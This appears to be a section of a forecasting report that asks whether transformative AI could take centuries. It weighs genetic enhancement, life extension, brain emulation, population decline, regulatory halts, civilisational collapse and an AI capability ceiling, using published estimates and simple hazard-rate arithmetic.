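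*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos would yield a gain of 11.5 IQ points. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) compares this gain to the difference between a clerical and a professional job. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) found a gain of only about 3 points from ten embryos, and 2.5 from the five that a typical IVF cycle produces.

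Nearly all of the gap between the two papers' estimates comes from how well the genetic score predicts IQ. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the predictable part of IQ has a standard deviation of 7.5 points among siblings, which in the formula above means a score that explains 50% of the variation. Karavani and colleagues used a real score, which explained 4.3% of the variation among 919 young Greek men. Replacing 50% with 4.3% in the formula cuts the gain from 11.5 to 3.4 points.

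How much better the scores can get is still in dispute. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online analysis of the state of the art in 2016 and 2017, calculates that common variants explain at least a third of the variation. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critic's essay, puts the limit lower, at 14%, because it counts only differences within families. A score based on the whole population also reflects advantages that parents pass on other than through genes, such as money and schooling, and these don't help anyone choose between siblings.

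| Source | Variation explained | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, using a real score | 4.3% | 3 points |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, upper limit | 14% | 6 points |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, upper limit | 33% | 9 points |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% | 11.5 points |

The lower half of this range is more believable for the next decade or two. *How to Make Superbabies*, by an advocate of enhancement, estimates that one company's service added 3 to 7 points. These averages assume the chosen embryo becomes a baby, but many embryos die during freezing or fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* put the realistic gain for two groups of IVF patients in 2016 at only 0.4 and 0.7 points.

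Karavani and colleagues calculated that choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of ten would multiply the gain by only 1.7 (the values of *k* above give 2.1). The result for any one child is also very uncertain. In one of their optimistic examples, a child selected from ten embryos still had about a 25% chance of a below-average IQ. They also tested selection for height using data from 28 large families with adult children. In most of these families, the child with the highest genetic score was not the tallest.

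### Breeding in a dish

Raising the average person's score by 45 points, this report's mark for large cognitive enhancement, would take a stronger method. Shulman and Bostrom proposed repeating the selection in a laboratory. Technicians would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and start again. Shulman and Bostrom thought each generation might take six months or less. At 11.5 points per round, four rounds would add 46 points in two years. At 3 points per round, it would take 15 rounds, or seven and a half years, still far less than one human generation.

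In these sums, every round adds as much as the first. But selection uses up genetic variation, and a score becomes less reliable as the embryos' DNA moves away from that of people in the original studies. The process would also need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be only distantly related to the parents who raised them. In a discussion titled *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, one commenter warned against predicting gains of hundreds of points from what breeders have done with farm animals, since animals bred for extreme yields of milk or meat would often do badly in the wild.

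The missing step is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Japanese researchers have made mouse eggs and sperm this way and bred healthy pups from them. In 2024 a team in Kyoto reported growing large numbers of the cells that develop into human eggs and sperm, but not eggs or sperm themselves. In September 2025 researchers in Oregon tried another method, moving the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs and making the eggs shed about half of the transferred chromosomes. About 9% of the 82 eggs developed for six days after fertilisation, and none of those embryos had a normal set of chromosomes. The method also uses up a donated egg for each new egg it makes, so it wouldn't supply the large numbers of eggs that repeated selection needs.

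Eggs and sperm must also carry the right chemical marks on their DNA, which tell the embryo which genes to use. Wrong marks can cause serious growth disorders. *Methods for strong human germline engineering* treats getting these marks right as a central problem, but lists several routes that its author considers plausible within two decades. The median Metaculus forecast for the first birth from an egg or sperm made from stem cells was 2033, according to *Iterated embryo selection*. Going from one birth to a dozen laboratory generations that doctors trust would still take much more progress, and *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* warns that repeated selection may not be feasible for decades.

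*Revolutionize livestock breeding in the future* sets out a very similar scheme for farm animals, and breeders have strong commercial reasons to try it, so progress in cattle should give early warning of progress in people. *Recent advancements to increase success in assisted reproductive technologies in cattle* points out that even with genetic scores, each generation of cattle still takes years because of pregnancy and the time needed to reach sexual maturity. If breeders can't get the scheme to work in cattle, it is unlikely to be close in people.

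### Editing embryos

Editing changes an embryo's DNA directly, so it doesn't depend on which variants the parents carry. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, with changes meant to protect them from HIV, and went to prison for it.

Raising intelligence through editing is much harder than correcting a single disease gene. *Embryo editing* calculates, from effects estimated in 2015, that 30 edits would add about 13.5 IQ points, or 0.45 points each. Adding 45 points would therefore take at least 100 edits, and probably many more, because the calculation starts with the largest effects. Many of the edits would also change the wrong letter of DNA, because genetic studies usually find a stretch that tends to accompany higher scores, not the exact letter responsible. This matters far more when editing than when choosing between whole embryos.

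Safety is a further obstacle. In 2020 researchers at Columbia University cut a single gene in human embryos and found that the cells often lost part or all of the chromosome carrying it. Newer tools change one letter of DNA without cutting both strands, which should reduce the damage. In 2025 Peter Visscher and colleagues calculated that changing a few variants could greatly lower a person's risk of diseases such as Alzheimer's. At least two American start-ups announced plans that year to develop embryo editing to prevent disease rather than raise intelligence.

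### What the law allows

Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. China made this a crime the following year. Since 2015, the US Congress has stopped the FDA from considering such trials. British law allows clinics to use only ordinary eggs and sperm, which also rules out those made from stem cells.

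Rules on embryo scores are much looser in the United States, where companies sell predictions of intelligence directly to parents. However, *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reports that professional societies do not consider the screening ready for clinical use, and *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* advises against using it on its own.

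Bans can change within a few years, but people's reluctance to use a technology may last longer. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that cloning an exceptionally able person would produce children with IQs 45 to 60 points above average (three to four standard deviations). That would meet this report's threshold without anyone needing to know which genes affect intelligence, but, as Ord observed, almost nobody wants to clone people.

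### Waiting for children to grow up

Suppose enhancement works and 10% of babies born from 2040 onwards have it. That share is generous, since IVF accounts for only 2% to 3% of American births. The first of these children turn 20 in 2060. In 2090, people aged 20 to 65 will have been born between 2025 and 2070, and only the last 30 of those 45 years include enhanced births. If the number of births stays level, 10% × 30/45, or about 7%, of people in this age group will be enhanced.

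| Year | Share of people aged 20–65 if 10% of births are enhanced | If 50% are |
|---|---|---|
| 2060 | 0% | 0% |
| 2075 | 3% | 17% |
| 2090 | 7% | 33% |
| 2105 | 10% | 50% |

If births fell, as many demographers expect, each new generation would be smaller than the one before and the change would be slower still.

Repeated selection would make the effect much larger without changing any of these dates. With a gain of 3 points, the average IQ of people aged 20 to 65 in 2090 would be 0.2 points higher, and there would be about 6% more people above 145. With a gain of 45 points, the average would be 3 points higher, but there would be about 26 times as many people above 145. That could transform science even if most people were unaffected. But the first people with this gain would be at school in the 2050s and would probably do little independent research before the late 2060s.

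Without laboratory-made eggs and sperm, parents could add to the gains only once per human generation. At 5 points each time and 28 years between generations, reaching 45 points would take nine generations, or about 250 years. This is one of the few routes that would take several centuries under ordinary assumptions.

### Are gains in life expectancy running out?

In *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues studied deaths from 1990 to 2019 in eight of the longest-lived countries, plus Hong Kong and the United States. They defined radical life extension as a rise in life expectancy of three years per decade, a much lower threshold than people commonly reaching 120. Life expectancy rose by about six and a half years on average over the period, but the gains slowed in most places. They concluded that no more than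 about 15% of women and 5% of men were likely to reach 100.

The slowdown is what one would expect from how death rates rise with age. In adults, the risk of dying doubles about every eight years. Halving it at every age therefore adds only about eight years of life, because people reach their old level of risk eight years later. If a treatment multiplies the death rate by *h*, the gain is roughly

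8 × log₂(1/*h*) years

Raising the typical lifespan from 85 to 120 requires cutting the death rate at every age by about 95%. Better treatment of one disease after another won't achieve that.

Critics can point to a long record of failed predictions that lifespans were near their limit. In 2002 Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed that the highest national life expectancy had risen by about two and a half years per decade since 1840, repeatedly passing supposed limits. In 1990 Olshansky himself and two colleagues thought life expectancy was unlikely to exceed 85, a level Hong Kong has since slightly exceeded. But more recent work supports him on the slowdown. In 2025 José Andrade and colleagues forecast that none of the generations born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries would live to 100 on average.

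A better reply is that past trends can't show what a drug that slowed ageing would do, since nobody has had one. Olshansky accepts this, and says his conclusion applies only if medicine can't markedly slow ageing. He also has a bet, to be settled in 2150, with the biologist Steven Austad, who thinks that someone alive in 2000 will live to 150.

### Testing a drug against death

Some drugs slow ageing in mice. In 2009 researchers found that rapamycin, which doctors use to prevent organ rejection, lengthened the lives of males by 9% and females by 14% when given to elderly mice. In 2025 a combination of rapamycin and a cancer drug extended mouse lifespans by around 30%. More ambitious groups are trying to return old cells to a younger state by briefly switching on genes that are active in embryos. In January 2026 the company Life Biosciences said that American regulators had cleared the first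 human trial of this method. The trial will test safety and eyesight in people with damaged optic nerves, but it won't measure lifespan.

A survival trial can be fairly quick if the participants are old. In a trial of 10,000 people, half of them on a drug that cuts the death rate by 20%, researchers would need about 840 deaths to detect the effect, by the rule for trial size in the previous section. If the yearly risk of death is 0.3% at age 50 and doubles every eight years, the trial would take about five years in 70-year-olds and about 15 in 50-year-olds. But the drug would add only about two and a half years of life.

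If a treatment immediately cut the death rate by 95%, a trial would make that obvious within a year, with about four deaths in the treated group and 85 in the control group. But the trial couldn't show that the protection would last another 50 years. A short trial also couldn't detect the benefit of a drug that people have to start in middle age to prevent damage in old age. If 60-year-olds began taking a successful treatment in 2040, the first of them would not turn 120 until 2100.

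A reliable marker of ageing would avoid much of this wait. The leading candidates are "clocks" that use chemical marks on a person's DNA to estimate how fast they are ageing. In a two-year American trial that asked people to eat 25% less, one clock ran 2% to 3% slower, but two others showed no clear change. Researchers need to know whether treatments that slow a clock also lengthen life before they can trust it, so they have to run at least a few of the long trials first. Tests in dogs could help, since dogs age faster, but a clock that works in dogs may fail in people.

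Funding is also scarce, and researchers have been trying for about a decade to pay for a six-year trial of metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, in 3,000 older people. By the 2040s, there could be good evidence that a drug adds a few healthy years of life. Proof that people can commonly live past 120 is very unlikely this century, even if someone soon invents a treatment that makes this possible.

### From the worm to a piece of mouse brain

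Whole brain emulation means building a computer model that reproduces how a particular brain works, through the same internal processes. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The language model might imitate her style very well. But if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or lack it.

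To build one, researchers have to map the brain's wiring, find out how its cells behave and run the resulting model. They have made the most progress on the wiring:

| Brain | What researchers have mapped |
|---|---|
| Roundworm, 302 neurons | The whole nervous system, first in 1986 and about ten times since |
| Adult fruit fly, about 140,000 neurons | Whole brains of both sexes |
| Mouse, about 70 million neurons | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or 0.2% of the brain, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections |
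| Human, about 86 billion neurons | One cubic millimetre, or about a millionth of the brain, with 104 neurons fully checked |

To make these maps, researchers cut a preserved brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. AI now does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron, adjusted for inflation, fell from $16,500 for the first worm mapped to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish.

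That means the price has halved about every five years. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion to map. If the price keeps falling at the same rate, it will reach $10 billion in the late 2070s. Better AI could bring that forward, but mammals' neurons are larger and more tangled than a young fish's, so the true starting price is probably higher. The images of one human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes), but new methods can compress such images up to 128-fold, so storage is a smaller problem than the raw size suggests.

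### A wiring diagram is not a working brain

Researchers have had the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* for 40 years, but their models still imitate only some of its simple behaviours. Models of the fruit fly correctly predict how certain circuits control feeding and grooming. The diagrams show which neurons connect, but little about how strong the connections are or when the neurons fire.

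*Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) explains why the rest is hard to work out. Two connections that look alike under a microscope can behave differently, depending on the proteins they contain. Chemicals that spread through the brain also change how whole circuits respond, and a preserved brain doesn't show which of them were active. Researchers can try to estimate the missing values from recordings of brain activity, but many different sets of values fit the same recordings.

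Recording every neuron would help, but no one can do it now. Researchers have recorded at most about a million neurons at once, in mice. If that number doubled every seven years, the rate Kording and colleagues give for electrical recordings, it would reach the number in a human brain in about 2140. Even that may be too optimistic, because tissue scatters light and strong illumination heats it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain extremely challenging for the foreseeable future.

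Kording and colleagues therefore want to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules. They would measure how cells in a piece of living tissue respond to drugs or light, map the same tissue in molecular detail, and train an AI model on many pairs of these measurements and maps. This needs large, standardised sets of paired data, which don't exist yet. They suggest starting with the retina, where scientists know the cell types well and can control the input exactly. They say the programme fails if the method doesn't work even there.

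Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published the first detailed roadmap for brain emulation in 2008. They estimated that a million-dollar computer could run a human brain by 2019 if simple models of neurons were enough, by 2033 if each cell needed a detailed electrical model, and by 2111 if the model had to follow individual molecules. They thought human emulation was possible before mid-century if the electrical models were enough. Computing speed has since become the lesser problem. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, one modern AI chip is fast enough to run a simple model of a mouse brain, but has too little memory. If their figure is scaled up to a human brain, the largest supercomputers are already fast enough to run a similar model.

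Nobody yet knows how much detail an emulation needs, and finding out will require a faithful emulation of at least one small animal. Given this uncertainty and the cost of mapping, the second half of this century looks more realistic for emulating a human brain than the roadmap's date. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a large investment could make it happen sooner.

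### Would any of this still happen if AI stalled?

Most of the AI that brain emulation depends on already exists. If AI stopped improving, brain mappers could keep using their current tracing software, and the models that Kording and colleagues propose require new data more than new kinds of AI. Emulation might even restart AI progress, because a working model of a brain could show how people learn so much from so few examples.

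Of the three, genetic enhancement depends least on AI. Polygenic scores come from fairly simple statistics applied to very large groups of people, and the hard part of making eggs and sperm is cell biology. AI could still help in smaller ways. *Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived In Vitro Gametogenesis and Synthetic Embryos* mentions hopes that it will help screen large numbers of embryos. Life extension depends more on AI, since Amodei and others count on it to speed up the search for treatments, though not the decades of follow-up.

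If AI progress stalls, the effect on these other technologies would depend on the cause. Biologists could continue their work if computer science lacked a key idea, but a depression or a major war would take money and people from all these fields at once. Public opposition could also spread, because a society that banned advanced AI might also ban genetically edited children.

If AI doesn't stall, advanced biotechnology will probably arrive too late to have much effect on the transition to transformative AI. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and even a child conceived that year with the best imaginable genes would still be in primary school in 2045. Genetic enhancement could matter far more if AGI proves very hard to build. If nobody has built it by 2100, people born in the 2040s through repeated genetic selection could already have spent three decades working on the problem.

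## What would have to be true for the transformation to take centuries?

If there is a 50% chance that the transformation will take at least 200 years, its probability must average less than 0.35% a year until 2226. The AI researchers whose combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 implied about 4% a year, roughly 12 times as much. A shrinking population, a ban, a collapse of civilisation or a limit on what AI can do might each lower the rate that far, but only if it began soon, lasted seven or eight generations, and held back genetic enhancement and brain emulation as well as AI.

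### The hazard-rate test

The yearly chance can vary, but its total over the 200 years has to stay below roughly 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Ten years at 7% would reach that limit, and so would 16 years at 4.2%. A forecaster who gives even odds to the transformation arriving by 2042 can therefore give even odds to a 200-year wait only if the yearly chance drops to zero in 2042 and stays there. A barrier that appears late in the century will probably come too late to keep the odds of a 200-year wait even.

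Uncertainty about the annual chance of transformation makes a very long wait more likely. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident that the chance is 4.2% a year and gives a 10% probability to its being 0.35%. Her average for the coming year is 3.8%. If she were certain that the chance was 3.8% every year, she would put the probability of waiting more than 200 years at 0.04%. Because she is uncertain, she should put it at 5%, over a hundred times higher, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the lower rate is right.

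An uneventful decade has a 97% chance of occurring if the rate is low and a 65% chance if it is high, so each one multiplies the odds that the rate is low by about 1.5.

| Year | Chance of no transformation so far | Her confidence in the low rate by then | Chance in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100% | 10% | 3.8% |
| 2036 | 68% | 14% | 3.7% |
| 2056 | 34% | 27% | 3.2% |
| 2076 | 19% | 44% | 2.5% |
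| 2126 | 8% | 85% | 0.9% |

A forecaster should barely change her mind after ten years without the transformation, but almost completely after a century without it. To forecast today that it will take several centuries, she needs a specific reason to think the chance of it happening in any given year is very low.

### Fewer people and fewer ideas

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out what would happen to technology if the population kept shrinking. Women in rich countries already have fewer than two children each on average, too few to keep numbers steady, and birth rates elsewhere are falling towards the same level. Jones used the equation for research progress introduced earlier, in which *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find and *c* the returns to more effort. Suppose technology now grows at a rate *g* and research effort falls at a rate *d*. Adding up the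 progress over *t* years gives

(*A*/*A*₀)ᵇ = 1 + (*bg*/*cd*) × (1 − e^(−*cdt*))

where *A*₀ is the level of technology today. The last bracket gets closer and closer to 1 but never reaches it, so technology can never rise by more than a factor of

(1 + *bg*/*cd*)^(1/*b*)

If *b* is 3, *c* is 1, and both rates are 1% a year, this is the cube root of 4, or 1.59. All future progress would raise technology by 59%, the equivalent of 46 years at today's pace. Half of that gain would come in the first 49 years. (Jones gives 85 to 133 years for the halfway point, but his formula produces those figures only if the population falls by 0.5% a year.) A small but stable population would not face this limit, because it would keep adding ideas for ever, though more slowly each year.

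The 59% limit applies to technology on average, and the formula gives a much higher limit for something that is still improving quickly. With the earlier figures for computer chips, a *b* of 0.2 and growth of 35% a year, chips could still become 30,000 times better even if research effort fell by 1% a year. The first thousandfold gain would take about 55 years, instead of 20 at a steady pace. Physical limits would probably stop chips from improving before then, but a shrinking population would not stop AI progress soon.

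History has examples of technology being lost and of it advancing despite a fall in population. Jones mentions Michael Kremer's observation that the people of Tasmania, cut off from the mainland, lost technology over thousands of years, though Kremer doubted that much could be inferred from this about the whole world. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people after 1347, yet Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type around 1450, when the population was still well below its old level.

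William MacAskill built a broader case for stagnation on this research in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He gave stagnation this century a 35% chance, higher than any other course he considered. He also argued that it could last very long. Even if it had a 90% chance of ending within a couple of centuries, a 10% chance of it lasting 10,000 years would bring its expected length above 1,000 years.

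*On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Schliesser, 2022) quotes MacAskill's view that a shrinking world would end up as if all its new technology came from one small country, such as Switzerland, and that progress would then be very slow. Switzerland does roughly 1% of the world's research. In the example above, growth takes about 118 years to fall to a tenth of today's rate and about 325 years to fall to a hundredth.

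Schliesser objects that MacAskill treats a growth model as a forecast, although Jones wrote that his results were "not a forecast". He adds that neither really considers raising education in the rest of the world to Switzerland's level. In the model, that would be a one-off but possibly large gain. Switzerland has about four times as many researchers per person as the world average, and matching that worldwide would make up for about 140 years of population decline at 1% a year.

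### Hanson's innovation pause

Robin Hanson also expects progress to stop, but for a more general reason. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, he argues that the rate of innovation depends on the size of the world economy, so an economy that shrank to half its peak would innovate at most half as fast. It would also lose the savings from large-scale production, and innovation wouldn't return to its old pace until the economy had regrown. One reader replied that this describes slower innovation, not a halt. That is true in any single year, but if the decline continues, the total amount of future innovation is limited, as in Jones's model.

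In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson calculates how much is left. If an economy that used to double every *D* years starts to halve every *H* years, its total output from then on equals what it would have produced in

*D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*)

more years of normal growth. With a doubling time of 24 years and a halving time of 60, the result is 43 years. Hanson assumed that growth would continue for about 30 years before the decline, which makes 73 years' worth of innovation in all. Other birth rates give between 58 and 92.

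The table shows how this would change different timelines. It assumes that the chance of transformation depends on innovation instead of calendar time, and that the pause lasts beyond 2226. The middle row is close to the rate implied by the LEAP panel's experts.

| Chance of transformation per year of normal progress | Chance of a wait over 200 years without a pause | With a pause after 73 years' worth of progress |
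|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 0.02% | 4% |
| 2% | 2% | 23% |
| 0.35% | 50% | 77% |

The pause can turn a timeline of several decades into one of several centuries, but it matters much less to someone who expects AI soon. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson said AGI probably wouldn't arrive until 2150, long after he expects progress to stall. Together, his two forecasts make a coherent case for a multi-century wait. But the 2150 date depends on his low opinion of impressive AI demonstrations, and AI has progressed much faster since 2020 than his earlier estimates implied.

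The decline may also start later than he assumed. The economist Dean Spears said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that United Nations demographers expect the world's population to peak in 2084. If economic growth lasted until then, about 100 years' worth of innovation would be left, and the 23% in the table would fall to 13%.

In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, Hanson predicts that the decline will last several centuries and end when insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, have replaced most other people. His estimate of its length is reasonable if the decline happens. There are about 400,000 Amish in North America, and their number doubles roughly every 20 years. At that rate, they would reach eight billion in about 290 years. Governments could end the decline much sooner by paying parents enough, but Hanson doubts political leaders would accept the social changes this would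 bring.

Jones and Hanson both accept that AI could break the link between population and progress. Hanson thinks it will be hard to build cheap human-level AI in time, but much weaker AI would help sustain progress. In Jones's example, technology keeps growing at 1% a year if research effort grows by 3%. If the number of researchers fell by 1% a year, each would have to get about 4% more done every year. AI has recently contributed far more than that to research at the leading AI companies. But 4% a year compounds to about 2,500-fold over two centuries, so an AI that stopped improving would only postpone the slowdown.

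By the time he appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, MacAskill had turned to working on AGI, and he now argues that AI could fit a century of progress into a decade.

### Could governments hold AI back for generations?

Countries have turned away from powerful technologies before. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9% today, partly because of accidents, public opposition and rising construction costs. Italy and Germany closed all their reactors, but France kept most of its reactors and China has built more than 50. A country that gave up nuclear power could burn coal or gas instead, and its neighbours' reactors did not threaten its security.

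Human germline editing comes closer to a worldwide halt. Most countries with a relevant policy forbid it, and few scientists have wanted to break the rules. In his interview with Wiblin, Toby Ord takes this as evidence that moral norms can stop a technology without inspectors in every laboratory. He argues that fewer researchers would try to build superintelligence if they came to see it as deeply wrong. But germline editing gave clinics little to sell that parents badly wanted, while AI already brings its makers more than $100 billion a year.

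The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August, Axios reported that month, and Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower progress in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Governments did not follow, and the American president promised never to stifle AI (*Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, Associated Press, 2026). The United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, 2026), but neither limits what a company can build.

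Ord told Wiblin that he would prefer a moratorium to a pause, because a pause ends automatically, while society would have to decide to lift a moratorium. He hasn't settled on what it should limit, which might be AI's abilities, the speed at which they grow, or the computing power that companies use for AI research. A speed limit alone could hardly make the transformation take centuries, because it would have to slow progress to about a twelfth of its present pace to stretch 16 years into 200.

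Ord thinks rival states could agree because the danger will become easier to see as AI improves. A country close to superintelligence might also provoke an attack from a rival that feared losing its nuclear deterrent, so racing ahead may be less attractive than it looks. Checking compliance would be hard, but he points out that the United States and the Soviet Union found unexpected ways to do it, such as sawing bombers in half and leaving the pieces where spy planes could see them. Governments might destroy equal numbers of AI chips in the same way.

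It is easier to imagine a treaty to halt AI than one that lasts 200 years. A treaty with a 1% chance of collapsing each year would have even odds of surviving for 69 years and only a 13% chance of surviving for 200. If any one of ten countries could end the halt by defecting, each could defect only about once in 3,000 years for the halt to have even odds of lasting 200. The record on nuclear weapons is much worse. Since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have all built them, an average of one country every 14 years. India and Pakistan never signed, and many countries that could have built a bomb chose not to, so the treaty achieved a great deal. A halt to AI would need a much better record, because a single country might be enough to end it.

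Enforcement would also get harder if research continued. The computing power needed for a given level of AI has halved about every eight months. Even if a ban slowed that progress tenfold, the requirement would fall a thousandfold in 67 years, and a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million. Governments would therefore have to restrict research and chips as well as large data centres. Ord suggests that the restrictions could extend to the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment if stockpiles of chips became a worry.

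Japan came closest to restraining technology for this long. From the 1630s its rulers cut off most foreign contact and controlled gun making, although historians dispute how far they meant to hold back weapons. The policy lasted more than 200 years because few outsiders threatened the country, and it ended after American warships arrived in 1853. A worldwide halt would have no outsiders to break it, but it would last for centuries only if every powerful state kept choosing it.

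Some people inside each country would also want the halt to end. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* argues that if fear of AI led to permanent stagnation, the loss would be comparable to human extinction. A halt could become easier to maintain as investors lost interest and people got used to it, as Ord hopes, but sick people and poor countries would have growing reason to object if they believed AI could help them.

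### War, lost chip factories and collapse

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. In his essay for Forethought, Ord suggests that by 2035 China might have invaded the island and cut off the West's largest supply. Replacing that supply would be slow, but it wouldn't take generations. The Taiwanese company TSMC announced its first advanced American factory in May 2020, and production began there in late 2024. Suppliers and experienced engineers are scarce, so rebuilding the whole industry might take 10 or 15 years, but companies could keep using their existing chips for part of that time.

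A world war would not necessarily cause a long delay either. West Germany and Japan both passed their pre-war output within about a decade of 1945, and the war sped up work on computers, radar and nuclear energy. Only a much greater disaster could delay AI for centuries. One way to estimate the recovery time is to calculate how long the survivors would take to restore the population. The world's population has never grown much faster than 2% a year.

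| Share of people killed | Recovery at 2% a year | Recovery at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 years | 70 years |
| 90% | 116 years | 231 years |
| 99% | 233 years | 463 years |

These figures are too long in one respect, because research doesn't need eight billion people. If nine in ten people died, about 800 million would remain, more than twice the present population of the United States. The figures may also be too short, since hunger, disease and further fighting could stop the population from growing for decades. Rome had about a million people at its height, and no European city was that large again until London around 1800, well over a thousand years later. But the delay was regional, and China and the Islamic world continued to develop new technology during much of it.

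Written knowledge would probably survive, because libraries worldwide hold copies of the same textbooks. Practical skill is easier to lose. American weapons makers stopped producing Fogbank, a secret material in some nuclear warheads, around 1989. When they tried to make it again after 2000, it took them about eight years, partly because they had kept few records and almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left. Making advanced chips requires thousands of such skills, spread across many countries. Copies of today's AI models might also survive, but most hard drives fail within decades, and a model can't run without working chips and reliable power.

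The survivors would know that AI was possible and roughly how to build it, so they wouldn't have to repeat seven decades of mistakes. But they would have less easy-to-extract coal and oil than the people who built the first industrial economies.

A collapse would also have to come early. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller showed that 70 years without a war among the great powers would not be very surprising even if the yearly risk were 2%. At that rate, there is a 28% chance of such a war by 2042. If one in ten of those wars killed 90% of humanity, and one in ten seems high, the chance of a collapse by then would be about 3%. Engineered pandemics would add to that chance, but nobody can estimate their risk with much confidence.

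### What if AI stopped improving now?

If AI stalled near its level of late 2026, it could prove difficult theorems and write most of a company's code, but it would still have poor judgement about research and need supervision on long jobs. Robots would remain clumsy. Other technologies have stalled in this way. Airliners cruise no faster today than the Boeing 707 did in 1958, because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound and the extra fuel costs too much. Concorde flew faster from 1976 to 2003, but few people could afford it.

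Air travel kept changing the world after planes stopped getting faster. Airlines carried about 100 million passengers in 1960 and now carry more than four billion a year, because flying became cheaper and safer. Existing AI could likewise keep changing the world even if its capabilities stopped improving. Stiennon (2026), a former OpenAI employee, thinks the AI in use at the start of that year was powerful enough to greatly transform the economy and politics. Arvind Narayanan, who is much more sceptical about rapid change, also thinks today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades.

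In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives even odds that AI will go from doing 90% of office jobs to clearly surpassing the greatest human experts within four years. He therefore expects superhuman AI to arrive before firms have finished adopting the earlier AI. If AI capabilities hit a ceiling first, companies could adopt the technology more slowly and design products, rules and training around a stable version instead of one that changes every few months.

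How much this would achieve depends on how many tasks today's AI can eventually take over. If the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, automating a third of them would raise output by 50%, and automating half would double it. Spread over 40 years, those gains would add about 1% and 1.8% a year to growth, which would be important but smaller than the effect of the Industrial Revolution. The effect on research could be larger. If existing AI eventually sped up science and engineering in general as much as METR thinks it has sped up Anthropic's research, it would roughly double the rate of technological progress, which is enough to count as transformative. This may not happen, because most fields depend more than software does on slow physical experiments. But even if AI never improved beyond today's level, the transformation wouldn't necessarily take centuries.

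For the transformation to take centuries, the ceiling would have to keep AI from transforming research and last for 200 years. People already learn new jobs and handle unfamiliar objects, so no law of physics prevents a machine from doing the same. The ceiling would exist because nobody could work out how to build such a machine. By Tom Davidson's count, a famous mathematical conjecture has about a one in 170 chance of being solved each year, which gives a median wait of 118 years. The idea missing from AI would have to be considerably harder to find than the proof of a typical famous conjecture, at a time when AI has begun to prove such conjectures itself. That is possible, particularly if AI needs several new ideas that depend on one another, but nothing in AI's recent progress suggests it.

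### Blocking all three routes

If AI progress ended permanently, genetic enhancement or brain emulation could still transform the world. Suppose each has even odds of doing so within 150 years, which is much later than their supporters expect. If the two are independent and their yearly chances are constant, there is only a 16% chance that neither transforms the world within 200 years. For even odds that AI, enhancement and emulation all fail to do so in that time, each would need about a 79% chance of failing, assuming they are independent and equally likely to succeed. The case for a multi-century timeline is therefore much stronger if it rests on a single cause that blocks all three than if it rests on three separate obstacles.

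| Cause | AI | Genetic enhancement | Brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking population | Slower, unless AI replaces the missing researchers | Slower, but enhanced researchers could make up for lost numbers | Slower |
| Ban on advanced AI | Blocked while the ban holds | Continues, unless opposition spreads to it | Slower if the ban limits chips, and perhaps illegal |
| Collapse of civilisation | Delayed by decades or centuries | Delayed as long or longer | Delayed as long or longer |
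| Technical ceiling | Blocked until somebody finds a new method | Continues | Continues, and might supply the new method |

A ban or a ceiling would mainly affect AI. A collapse would stop all three technologies, but only if it were extremely severe. A shrinking population would slow all three, but they could also reverse the decline. Jones notes that if medicine could prevent nearly all deaths, the population could grow even with few births. Repeated embryo selection could also give a smaller population many more exceptionally able researchers.

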